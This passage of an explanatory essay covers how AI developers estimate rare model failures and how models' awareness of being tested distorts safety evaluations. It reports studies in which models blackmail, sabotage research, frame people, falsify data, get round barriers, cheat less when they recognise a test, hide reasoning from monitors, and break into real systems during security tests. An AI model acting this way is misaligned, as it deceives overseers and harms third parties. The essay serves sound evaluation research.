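Newer models may do better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test on questions about breathing problems, with 50 high-risk responses from each model. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 8 per cent of these responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16 per cent and Grok 4.1 in 22 per cent. The cases differed from those used to test earlier models, so the lower rates do not prove that models have improved.

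ChatGPT Health also answered from a single written description. A scenario in which the patient gets worse over several messages would better test the weakness Ramaswamy and colleagues found, and would be more like a mannequin case.

### Known and unknown dangers

A scripted emergency for doctors tests only dangers that someone already knows about. Canada's task force chose its compulsory scenarios from suggestions, so it could include only emergencies that someone had thought of. This is less of a problem in medicine, because doctors have had a long time to learn how anaesthetics go wrong. AI systems are newer, and they can fail in situations that people find easy, such as a row of cones across a lane.

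Search can find some of these unexpected failures because tests of an AI system are easy to repeat. An auditor can rewind a test and try ten different remarks from a colleague, and the system won't remember the earlier attempts as a medical resident would.

However, once a search finds a failure, that failure becomes a known danger too. Developers can add it to their catalogue and train the next model to avoid it, just as Canadian programmes can prepare residents for the compulsory scenarios. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not resort to blackmail in one of them. But Lynch and colleagues found new failures in later Claude models when they tested different situations.

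## Estimating how often an AI system fails in rare cases

A search can prove that a failure is possible, but developers also need to know how likely it is. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one answer out of a hundred, its developers should probably fix it before release. Even if the rate is only one in a billion, a service that gives a billion answers a day will give dangerous advice about once a day.

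*Rare-event estimation* covers statistical methods that measure a small failure probability with far fewer trials than plain sampling, in which testers run the system many times and count the failures. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center, defines the probability in question as

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

M is the model, and D describes which inputs it receives and how often. C is a test that returns 1 when the output is a failure.

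For most chatbots, chance affects the answer as well as the input. A language model builds its answer from *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and usually picks each one partly at random. The same question can therefore get a refusal thousands of times and a harmful answer once.

### Why counting failures takes too long

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a particular question once in every 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks the question 500 times has a 95 per cent chance of seeing no harmful answers. Using the rule of three, the tester could then conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.6 per cent, which is 60 times the true rate.

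For a failure rate *p* and *n* attempts, the typical error of the estimate, as a share of the true rate, is

relative error = √[(1 − p) / (n × p)].

When *p* is 1 in 10,000, reducing the error to about 9 per cent takes roughly 1.25 million attempts. A failure ten times rarer takes ten times as many. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate that measuring a one-in-a-billion event to within 10 per cent would take about 100 billion attempts. A person or another AI model would also have to judge every output.

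### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* avoids most of this work by testing a version of the model that fails more often, then correcting for the difference. Pollsters do something similar when they interview extra people from a small group and give each person less weight in the total.

The altered version is usually a copy of the same model that researchers have made less cautious. They collect *k* outputs from it and estimate the original model's failure rate as

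P̂ = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

Here *h* is 1 if output xᵢ is a failure and 0 otherwise, *p* is the probability that the original model produces that output, and *q* is the probability that the altered version does. The ratio p/q is the output's weight. If the altered version produces a certain harmful answer 2,000 times as often as the original, each appearance counts for 1/2,000. On average the estimate equals the true rate, as long as the altered version can produce every failure that the original can.

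Take the model that fails once in 10,000 attempts, and suppose that the altered version fails 20 per cent of the time, with a weight of 0.0005 for every failure. Out of 500 outputs, about 100 will be failures, so

P̂ = 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

The number of failures will typically differ from 100 by about nine, a relative error of about 9 per cent. Plain sampling would need 2,500 times as many outputs for the same accuracy.

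### Why uneven weights reduce the saving

In practice, an altered version makes some failures much more common than others. Suppose the original model has two kinds of failure, A and B, each occurring once in 20,000 attempts. The altered version still fails 20 per cent of the time, but 19.8 per cent of its outputs are A failures and only 0.2 per cent are B failures. Each A failure then has a weight of about 0.00025, and each B failure has a weight of 0.025, about a hundred times more.

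On average, 500 outputs will include one B, which will contribute as much to the estimate as all the As together. The chance of drawing no B is 37 per cent, and the estimate will then be about half the true rate. With two Bs, it will be about 50 per cent too high. The typical error rises from 9 to 50 per cent, and reducing it to 9 per cent again would take nearly 16,000 outputs. That is still 80 times as efficient as plain sampling, down from 2,500 times.

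Yang and colleagues separate the two sources of error in a formula:

(relative error)² = (1/k) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where *r* is the altered version's failure rate and χ² measures how unevenly it has increased the different failures. If it has increased them all by the same factor, χ² is zero, as in the first example. In the second, χ² is about 24.

Testers cannot always tell when this has happened. If no B appears among the 500 outputs, all the weights they see are equal, and the estimate looks more reliable than it is.

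Long outputs make the weights more uneven, because an output's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the two versions differ by 1 per cent at each token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 145 over 500 tokens.

### Repeating the same harmful request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first used plain sampling to measure how often apparently safe models fail. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with a deceptive email, without any wording meant to bypass the models' safety training. For each request, they collected one answer with the model choosing the most likely token at every step, then 10,000 answers with the model sampling tokens at random, as chatbots normally do.

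| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one answer per request would have given the middle three models similar results, although they differ greatly over many attempts. The percentages may not apply to the much larger commercial models of 2026.

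An AI judge labelled the answers, and even a very accurate judge can distort results at this scale. If it wrongly labelled one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, it would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63 per cent of requests, even if the model never gave one. This judge must be more accurate than that, because it found harmful answers for only 17.9 per cent of the requests to Olmo-3-7B. If it is about as accurate for every model, false alarms can explain only a small part of the 74 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

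False alarms also limit how small a failure rate any method can measure. If a model fails once in a million attempts and the judge gives a false alarm once in 100,000, the measured rate will be about 11 times the true rate. Missed failures may be more dangerous. Angell and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm in ways that the judge does not detect.

### How well the reweighted estimates hold up

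Angell and colleagues then altered each model's internal processing to make harmful answers more likely, but kept the altered model close enough to the original to prevent extreme weights in the estimates. The reweighted estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. The researchers also used the method for two faults that can occur in reply to innocent questions, flattering the user and inventing facts. The rarer the fault, the fewer outputs the method needed compared with plain sampling.

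The comparison is most convincing for failures considerably more common than one in 10,000, because a one-in-10,000 failure appears only once, on average, in the 10,000 plain samples used as the reference. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which plain sampling had found no harmful answers, so the comparison could not test the method on the rarest failures.

Yang and colleagues were able to run a harder test because they chose events whose true probability they could calculate accurately, such as a particular token appearing somewhere in a short passage. They trained an altered version of the model for each of more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For a set of events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling, even with training counted. The estimates were still rough. With 128 outputs per estimate,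 about one in 20 was wrong by a factor of 16 or more. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, but not to determine which of two similar models is safer. The models were also small, and the appearance of a token is much easier to define than a harmful action.

### Small changes in wording

An accurate estimate for one request can be far off for a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the rewording that had the highest rate.

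That example is the worst of 25, so a typical rewording would matter less. But with millions of users, many will ask the same thing in different words, and a few wordings could cause most of the harmful answers. A test may miss those wordings even if it measures the failure rate for one wording very precisely.

### Failures that the altered version never produces

Importance sampling errs most when the altered version fails in different ways from the original. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studied models given extra training to write secure code. In one task, the model had to compare two secret codes in a way that always takes the same time, because the timing of an ordinary comparison can leak information. The failures were so rare that 2,000 attempts typically produced none.

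Their altered versions reversed the effect of the security training by varying amounts. Besides reweighting, they tried extrapolating from a setting where failures were common. They measured the failure rate there and how quickly it was changing, then extended a straight line on a logarithmic scale back to the original model. With about 1,000 labelled outputs per setting, plus unlabelled ones to choose the setting, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting.

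For one programming task, the true failure rate was about 1.2 in 10,000. The altered version produced none of the original model's faulty programs, and reweighting gave an estimate about 75 times too low. Extending the trend gave an estimate only 31 per cent too high. Reweighting was usually the better method when the altered version reproduced nearly all the original's failures. Extending the trend also gave one estimate that was eight times too low and another that was five times too high.

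An auditor cannot know in advance which case applies, because checking whether the altered version reproduces the original's failures requires examples of those failures. Running both methods on the same outputs helps somewhat, since a large disagreement suggests that at least one is wrong, but both can be wrong even when they agree.

### Forecasting from the largest observed risks

The methods above estimate the failure rate for a chosen input. A developer with millions of users also needs to know how dangerous the worst input will be. To estimate this, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) adapts *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

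The researchers first measure a failure probability for every input in a test set, even if no failure has occurred. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one input in *n* reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that, for large *n*, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same proportion each time *n* increases tenfold. The researchers estimate that proportion from the ten riskiest inputs.

For example, suppose one input in 100 has a failure probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. In powers of ten, those probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size. If the pattern continues:

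| One input in | Has a failure probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% |

A test of 1,000 inputs could therefore warn a developer that the worst of a million would fail about once in 20 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models with questions meant to elicit instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes and models, the figure was 72 per cent. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

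A factor of ten either way is a wide margin. Most of these experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which understates the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment that checked whole answers, the forecasts were right 75 per cent of the time about whether the worst question would produce a harmful answer in more than half of attempts.

Many low-risk inputs can together pose more danger than the single worst input. If each of a million inputs has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent. Researchers can estimate this total risk from the same set of measurements.

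The forecast fails when the test set lacks the kind of input that is most dangerous. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a prompt that occurs once in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably not include it, while a service that received ten billion prompts would receive it about a hundred times. They also tried the forecast on toxic messages from real users, scoring each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models. In one of the worse cases, it was about 60 times too low, although the test and prediction sets were random samples of the same messages.

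Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the expected pattern. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the average squared error of the forecast about 60-fold and reduced the worst risks. A developer would still have to show that the forecast had become more accurate for failures the training did not cover.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

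*Splitting* methods divide a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For a driverless car, testers might first find the simulated journeys in which it comes within five metres of a pedestrian, then those within two metres, then those within half a metre, and finally those in which it hits the pedestrian. The probability of a collision is

P(collision) = P(within 5 m) × P(within 2 m, given within 5 m) × … × P(collision, given within 0.5 m).

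At each step, testers keep the most dangerous cases and make small random changes to them. They discard any new case that is less dangerous than the current threshold, so the remaining cases gradually get closer to failure.

If six steps each have a probability of one in ten, the whole event has a probability of one in a million. With 1,000 cases at each step, testers need about 6,000 trials for a relative error of roughly 23 per cent, compared with over 18 million for plain sampling. This assumes the cases are independent, but in practice many cases at the later steps are slight variations of a few earlier ones, which makes the estimate less accurate.

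Text is harder to change gradually than a car's position, because replacing one word can alter the whole meaning. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, instead made small changes to the numbers inside a model as it processed text. They estimated how often very small models would choose a particular next token when the probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for text leading the model to choose that token often found none and returned an estimate of zero.

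Parulekar and Liu also found that their method was generally more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but an older method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates counted more. A regulator deciding whether to allow a dangerous system might reasonably prefer an estimate that tends to be too high, while a developer choosing which of many faults to fix first would want the most accurate estimate.

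*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied splitting using only a model's answers. The team tested ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for answers that were far too long, and also tested the open models for endless repetition. Some estimates took as few as 200 trials. Splitting suits these faults because an answer can be slightly or much too long. But many serious failures have no obvious intermediate stages. As Yang and colleagues note, an agent either deletes important data or does not, and it may be hard to say which of its harmless runs came closest to doing so.

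### Who can use each method

The methods differ in how much access to the model they require.

| Method | What it estimates | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues, Yang and colleagues) | Failure rate for one input | The model's internal parameters |
| Extending a trend (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Failure rate for one input or a set of inputs | Token probabilities from two versions of the model |
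| Forecasting from the largest risks (Jones and colleagues) | Risk from the worst of many inputs | Output probabilities, or a large number of answers to each input |
| Splitting inside the model (Parulekar and Liu) | How often varied inputs lead to a chosen token | The model's internal activity |
| Splitting by severity (Eshra and colleagues) | How often varied inputs lead to a severe fault | Answers only |

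A developer can use any of these methods. An outside body that can only send questions to a commercial model is limited to splitting by severity and the more expensive form of forecasting. It would need the developer's cooperation to check most of these estimates.

### Long tasks

Angell and colleagues tested single answers, but an agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task. If it had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of a serious mistake at each of 200 steps, it would make one in about 0.2 per cent of tasks. Real steps are not independent, because a wrong assumption at the start can affect everything that follows, and a check halfway through may catch the mistake.

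Testers also have to simulate how users and software respond to the agent. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to simulate the results of an agent's commands. Another model then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. At first, it chose wrongly 11.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code and other aids, the error rate rose to 49.5 per cent, about the same as guessing. Even a believable session can leave out the unusual event that would have caused a failure.

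### From test conditions to real use

A failure rate for one situation becomes a failure rate in real use only when combined with how often that situation occurs:

P(failure in use) = Σ P(situation) × P(failure in that situation).

Suppose an AI anaesthesia system mishandles exactly 10 per cent of simulated anaphylaxis cases. In the UK, that would mean about 23 mishandled cases a year at the audit rate of anaphylaxis, or about 118 at the higher rate from the four-day survey, and more simulations could not show which figure was right.

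Anaphylaxis has two counts, but nobody has counted many of the situations in which an AI agent could do serious harm. For example, a tester can measure how often an agent tampers with records after discovering that its employer has committed fraud, but not how often companies will put an agent in that position.

Williams and colleagues start from records of real use, so they don't have to list situations. They take conversations with an earlier model, remove its reply to a user's message, and have the new model reply instead. An AI judge then looks for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations across four releases, with account details and other identifying information removed.

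Their predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When the rate of a particular misbehaviour changed by at least half, they correctly predicted the direction 84 per cent of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many rates had barely changed, which made that assumption hard to beat.

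The largest error was for a fault in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, 21 times as many. They attributed most of the error to differences between the simulated and real software. Without those differences, their largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold.

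This approach is still plain sampling, so it cannot measure the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations more often and then correcting for the oversampling, which would apply importance sampling to the inputs. If records showed that a dangerous situation arises once in 100,000 conversations, and the model failed in one of every 1,000 such situations in separate tests, the combined rate could be estimated at one in 100 million without simulating that many conversations.

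This works only for situations that appear in the records. Conversations with an old model include few examples of tasks that only the new model can do. The OpenAI sample also excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and use through other companies' software, where the risks may differ.

Frequencies can also change after release. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, though changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. People who want to misuse a system make the frequencies even harder to predict, because once someone shares a wording that works, a request that was one in a million last month may become common.

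## Whether an AI system behaves the same in a test as in use

A doctor in a simulation centre expects an emergency and knows that nobody can die. Expecting trouble makes it easier to spot, so the doctor may recognise malignant hyperthermia faster there than during ordinary work. Knowing that the patient is a mannequin removes some of the fear, which could help the doctor think clearly or make the doctor careless. An examiner's presence could also raise or lower the score, because some people are more thorough when watched and others go blank.

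There is some evidence that expecting an emergency raises scores. Neville and colleagues' residents, who had recently had a class on malignant hyperthermia, typically recognised it, while the unsuspecting Mayo Clinic team at first did not. But the doctors and patients were different, so the comparison cannot measure the bias. Researchers would need to watch the same doctors manage the same emergency in a simulation and in real life, and real cases are too rare for that. An unannounced drill removes the expectation, but once staff see the mannequin, they know that nobody can die.

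Tests of AI systems have a similar problem. An AI system has *test awareness* when it recognizes that people are evaluating it rather than using it for real. This distorts the results only if the system then behaves differently.

### Measuring test awareness

The simplest way to find out whether a model can tell a test from real use is to ask it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests. The score was how often a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

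Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 the same kind of question about its own conversations. They also had another model search GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks for unwanted behaviour, and for thoughts about how someone would grade or monitor it.

| Source of the conversation | GPT-5.2 called it a test when asked | Reasoning said it was an alignment test | Reasoning considered grading or monitoring |
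|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use, built from past conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming against developers | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| AIME, a school mathematics contest | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

A model can recognise a test when asked, even if it did not consider whether it was being tested during the task. GPT-5.2 identified nearly all the AIME problems as tests, but its reasoning while solving them seldom mentioned grading. To identify tests, it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from people trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

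A model's reasoning gives more direct evidence of what happened during a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Apollo found references to being tested in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum reasoning setting, the figure was 50.6 per cent. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

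A model may also recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra could control this reasoning better than earlier models could and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, that is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the model didn't recognise one.

Researchers can check a model's internal activity, recorded as long lists of numbers, for signs that it is aware of being tested even when it doesn't write this. They compare the activity during known tests with the activity during ordinary conversations and use the difference as a signal to look for elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies this method to six openly available models and compares the signal with what the models write.

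Anthropic also checks whether the awareness affected a decision. An investigator examines the internal activity behind each test transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The score does not indicate whether the choice became better or worse, and cheema objects that Anthropic published little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

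### Changing the awareness to see what happens

Testers can estimate the effect by changing only how test-like a situation seems. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that gave models a tempting way to cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

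Fable 5.2 could therefore look about five times as honest as it is in a test it recognised. This result comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. But it fits another of peralice's observations. Fable 5.2 cheated on about 10 per cent of runs across a set of planted traps, a third of Claude Opus 5.5's rate, yet it still exploited flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark with no planted traps.

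Telling a model that it is not in a test can make it less likely to treat the situation as one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers built to produce a particular marker when it treats a situation as a test. A sentence saying that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker to nearly zero. A sentence saying that the model was in deployment had much less effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate a deployed model.

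Testers can also change the internal signal directly, which is called *steering*:

h′ = h + λv.

Here *h* is the model's internal activity at one stage of processing, *v* is the direction that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations, and λ sets the strength of the change. A negative λ weakens the signal along *v*.

Anthropic tried this on Claude Mythos Preview. Suppressing the signal increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with people trying to misuse the model, according to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. This suggests the unaltered tests had made the model look safer than it was. Some of the increase could instead be a side effect of interfering with the model. Researchers can check for this by making changes of the same size in unrelated directions.

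A small effect from steering would not prove that test awareness is harmless either. The specially built model was designed to respond to test awareness, yet steering changed its behaviour less than a sentence in its instructions did.

OpenAI used a simpler check when it simulated Astra's work on 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, 53 per cent fewer than the 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning also mentioned being in a test more often, in 9.6 per cent of tasks against 2.8 per cent. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer severe flags. Stated awareness therefore does not explain Astra's lower number of flags, though unstated awareness still might.

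### When a model treats reality as a test

Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models given extra training in pleasing people seemed better at detecting the signs of a test. In one model, strengthening internal features linked to flattery raised test awareness about as much as strengthening features linked to scheming. Models may therefore sometimes misbehave in tests because researchers seem to expect it, as a resident might order dantrolene because the examiner seems to want it.

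A model can do damage if it mistakes a real situation for a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A doctor would be in a similar position if an instructor said that a living patient was a mannequin. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

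The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra similar security challenges in which every tool and website was an imitation. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets on the imitation internet in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation.

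If Astra attacks only when it correctly identifies a simulation, these results are much weaker evidence of danger in real use. But according to the institute, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before exceeding their limits, so an AI system that is safe only when it can tell a simulation from real use is not very safe.

### Making tests harder to recognise

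Developers can try to remove the clues that distinguish a test from real use. For the Astra simulation, OpenAI again had another model imitate the responses of the employees' software. A judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

Astra's reasoning still mentioned being in a test about 13 times as often as the reasoning in the original sessions (9.6 per cent against 0.76 per cent). OpenAI puts more weight on the judge's result, because several models produced the original sessions and those models may differ in how readily they mention tests. But Astra could have noticed clues that the judge missed.

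Tests of extreme situations are particularly hard to disguise. Anthropic explained, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, why it had not published full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and a false accusation of financial crime. The model had often written that it was in a test. Since all the tests were variants of three basic stories, Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised many of the other tests without mentioning it.

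Testers could make a security test fully realistic by connecting it to real systems, but its failures would then have real consequences, which is also why medicine uses mannequins. The AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended limits that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

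### Tests built from real conversations

Williams and colleagues avoid most of the clues that a conversation is a test by having a new model continue real conversations between users and an older model. GPT-5.2 classified these simulated conversations as tests about as often as it did real ones.

Developers can also compare the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the actual rates after release. Williams and colleagues did this for 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model and found a correlation of 0.91. This is less impressive than it sounds, because common faults tend to remain more common than rare ones, so a forecaster who assumed that nothing would change could also achieve a high correlation.

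A more demanding check is whether the method predicts changes. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's older tests, which reuse prompts that had caused trouble before:

| Changes in the rate of disallowed content between models | Simulated use predicted the direction | Older tests predicted the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| All changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

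For example, answers that helped with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5. The simulation had predicted this fall, but the older tests had pointed to a rise. Neither method predicted an increase in disallowed sexual content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the most convincing because the researchers fixed them before looking at the data from real use, although they had improved the method after the model's release. Overall, these forecasts did no better than assuming no change, and they included the 21-fold error about the browser calculator. Developers can therefore use such predictions to detect large changes in known faults, but cannot rely on the exact rates.

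The same AI judge labels the conversations before and after release. If it misses a subtle kind of deception, the predicted and observed rates may agree even though both are too low.

Outside testers face a further difficulty because companies keep their users' conversations private. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) explores public conversations as a substitute. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent private data. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

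Past conversations are least useful for studying rare events. Williams and colleagues calculated that their audit of about 700,000 conversations from after the release could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred at least once in 35,000 replies. Even this assumes that the audit finds every kind that appears ten times or more. For anything rarer, testers have to stage the situation, which reintroduces clues that the system is being tested.

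### Training to the test

A model can also pass a test because its training included very similar situations, whether or not it recognises the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic. They started with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs on three tests involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They gave copies of the model different kinds of extra training.

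| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with the AI behaving well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with the AI also explaining its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

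Training an AI system on scenarios like those in the tests did not reduce its misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

The advice conversations were much less like the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Yet they reduced misbehaviour on the tests about as much with one twenty-eighth of the material, and the resulting model did better on a separate audit. The reduction depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, and when they skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

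Models that Anthropic released show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included scenarios like the tests, almost never used blackmail in those tests. In situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training had no scenarios like the tests.

A resident who has memorised the malignant hyperthermia scenario is in much the same position. The resident can pass by ordering dantrolene at the right moment, then order it again for the next patient, whose heart rate is rising for a different reason. The advice conversations were more like a debriefing, because they explained why one action was better than another.

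Examiners can detect memorisation by using a scenario that candidates have not seen, and AI developers can do the same. OpenAI built some of its tests after Astra's training was complete. In one, an agent working on a task met a warning or barrier that it should have respected. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64 per cent of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra in 19 per cent. Astra could not have learned these particular tests in training, so the improvement is better evidence of a general change, although a model can still recognise a new test as a test.

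### Allowing for the awareness that remains

Testers can try to correct their results for test awareness. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its test runs. It fails at a rate r₁ in those runs and r₀ in the others. The failure rate that testers observe is

observed rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀.

The rate of interest is r₀, because the model will treat most real situations as real. In the worst case, the model never fails when it recognises the test. Then r₁ is zero and

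r₀ = observed rate / (1 − a).

If the model recognises 5 per cent of the runs as tests, as GPT-5.2 did with simulated conversations, the observed rate needs very little correction, but if it recognises 99 per cent, the true rate could be 100 times the observed rate.

In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 per cent. Across all of Apollo's samples, its reasoning mentioned a test 41.1 per cent of the time. If it recognised the same share of the 10,000 runs as tests, the corrected rate, for runs it didn't recognise, would be at most 0.29 per cent. If it recognised 99 per cent without saying so, the corrected rate could be 17 per cent. Nobody knows the true share, so the correction could be very small or very large.

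*Deployment Awareness* argues that test awareness is less dangerous than it seems, because a model that recognises most tests will still miss some. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 17 per cent but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognised 99 per cent of 10,000 test runs, it would miss 100 and fail in about 17 of those. Testers would see that something was wrong, but with only about 17 failures in 10,000 runs, they could easily mistake a common fault for a rare one.

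The argument also assumes that the model fails to recognise tests more or less at random. Haiku 4.5's tests were variations on three stories, so a model that recognised one variant would probably recognise the rest. Running thousands more variants would then add little. Testers would do better to write new stories or take situations from real use.

A model's awareness of being tested is manageable when testers are looking for everyday faults, because they can build tests from past conversations that models rarely recognise as tests, and can soon correct their predictions using results from real use. They have neither advantage when testing for rare, dramatic situations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that this awareness is more common than the company believes.

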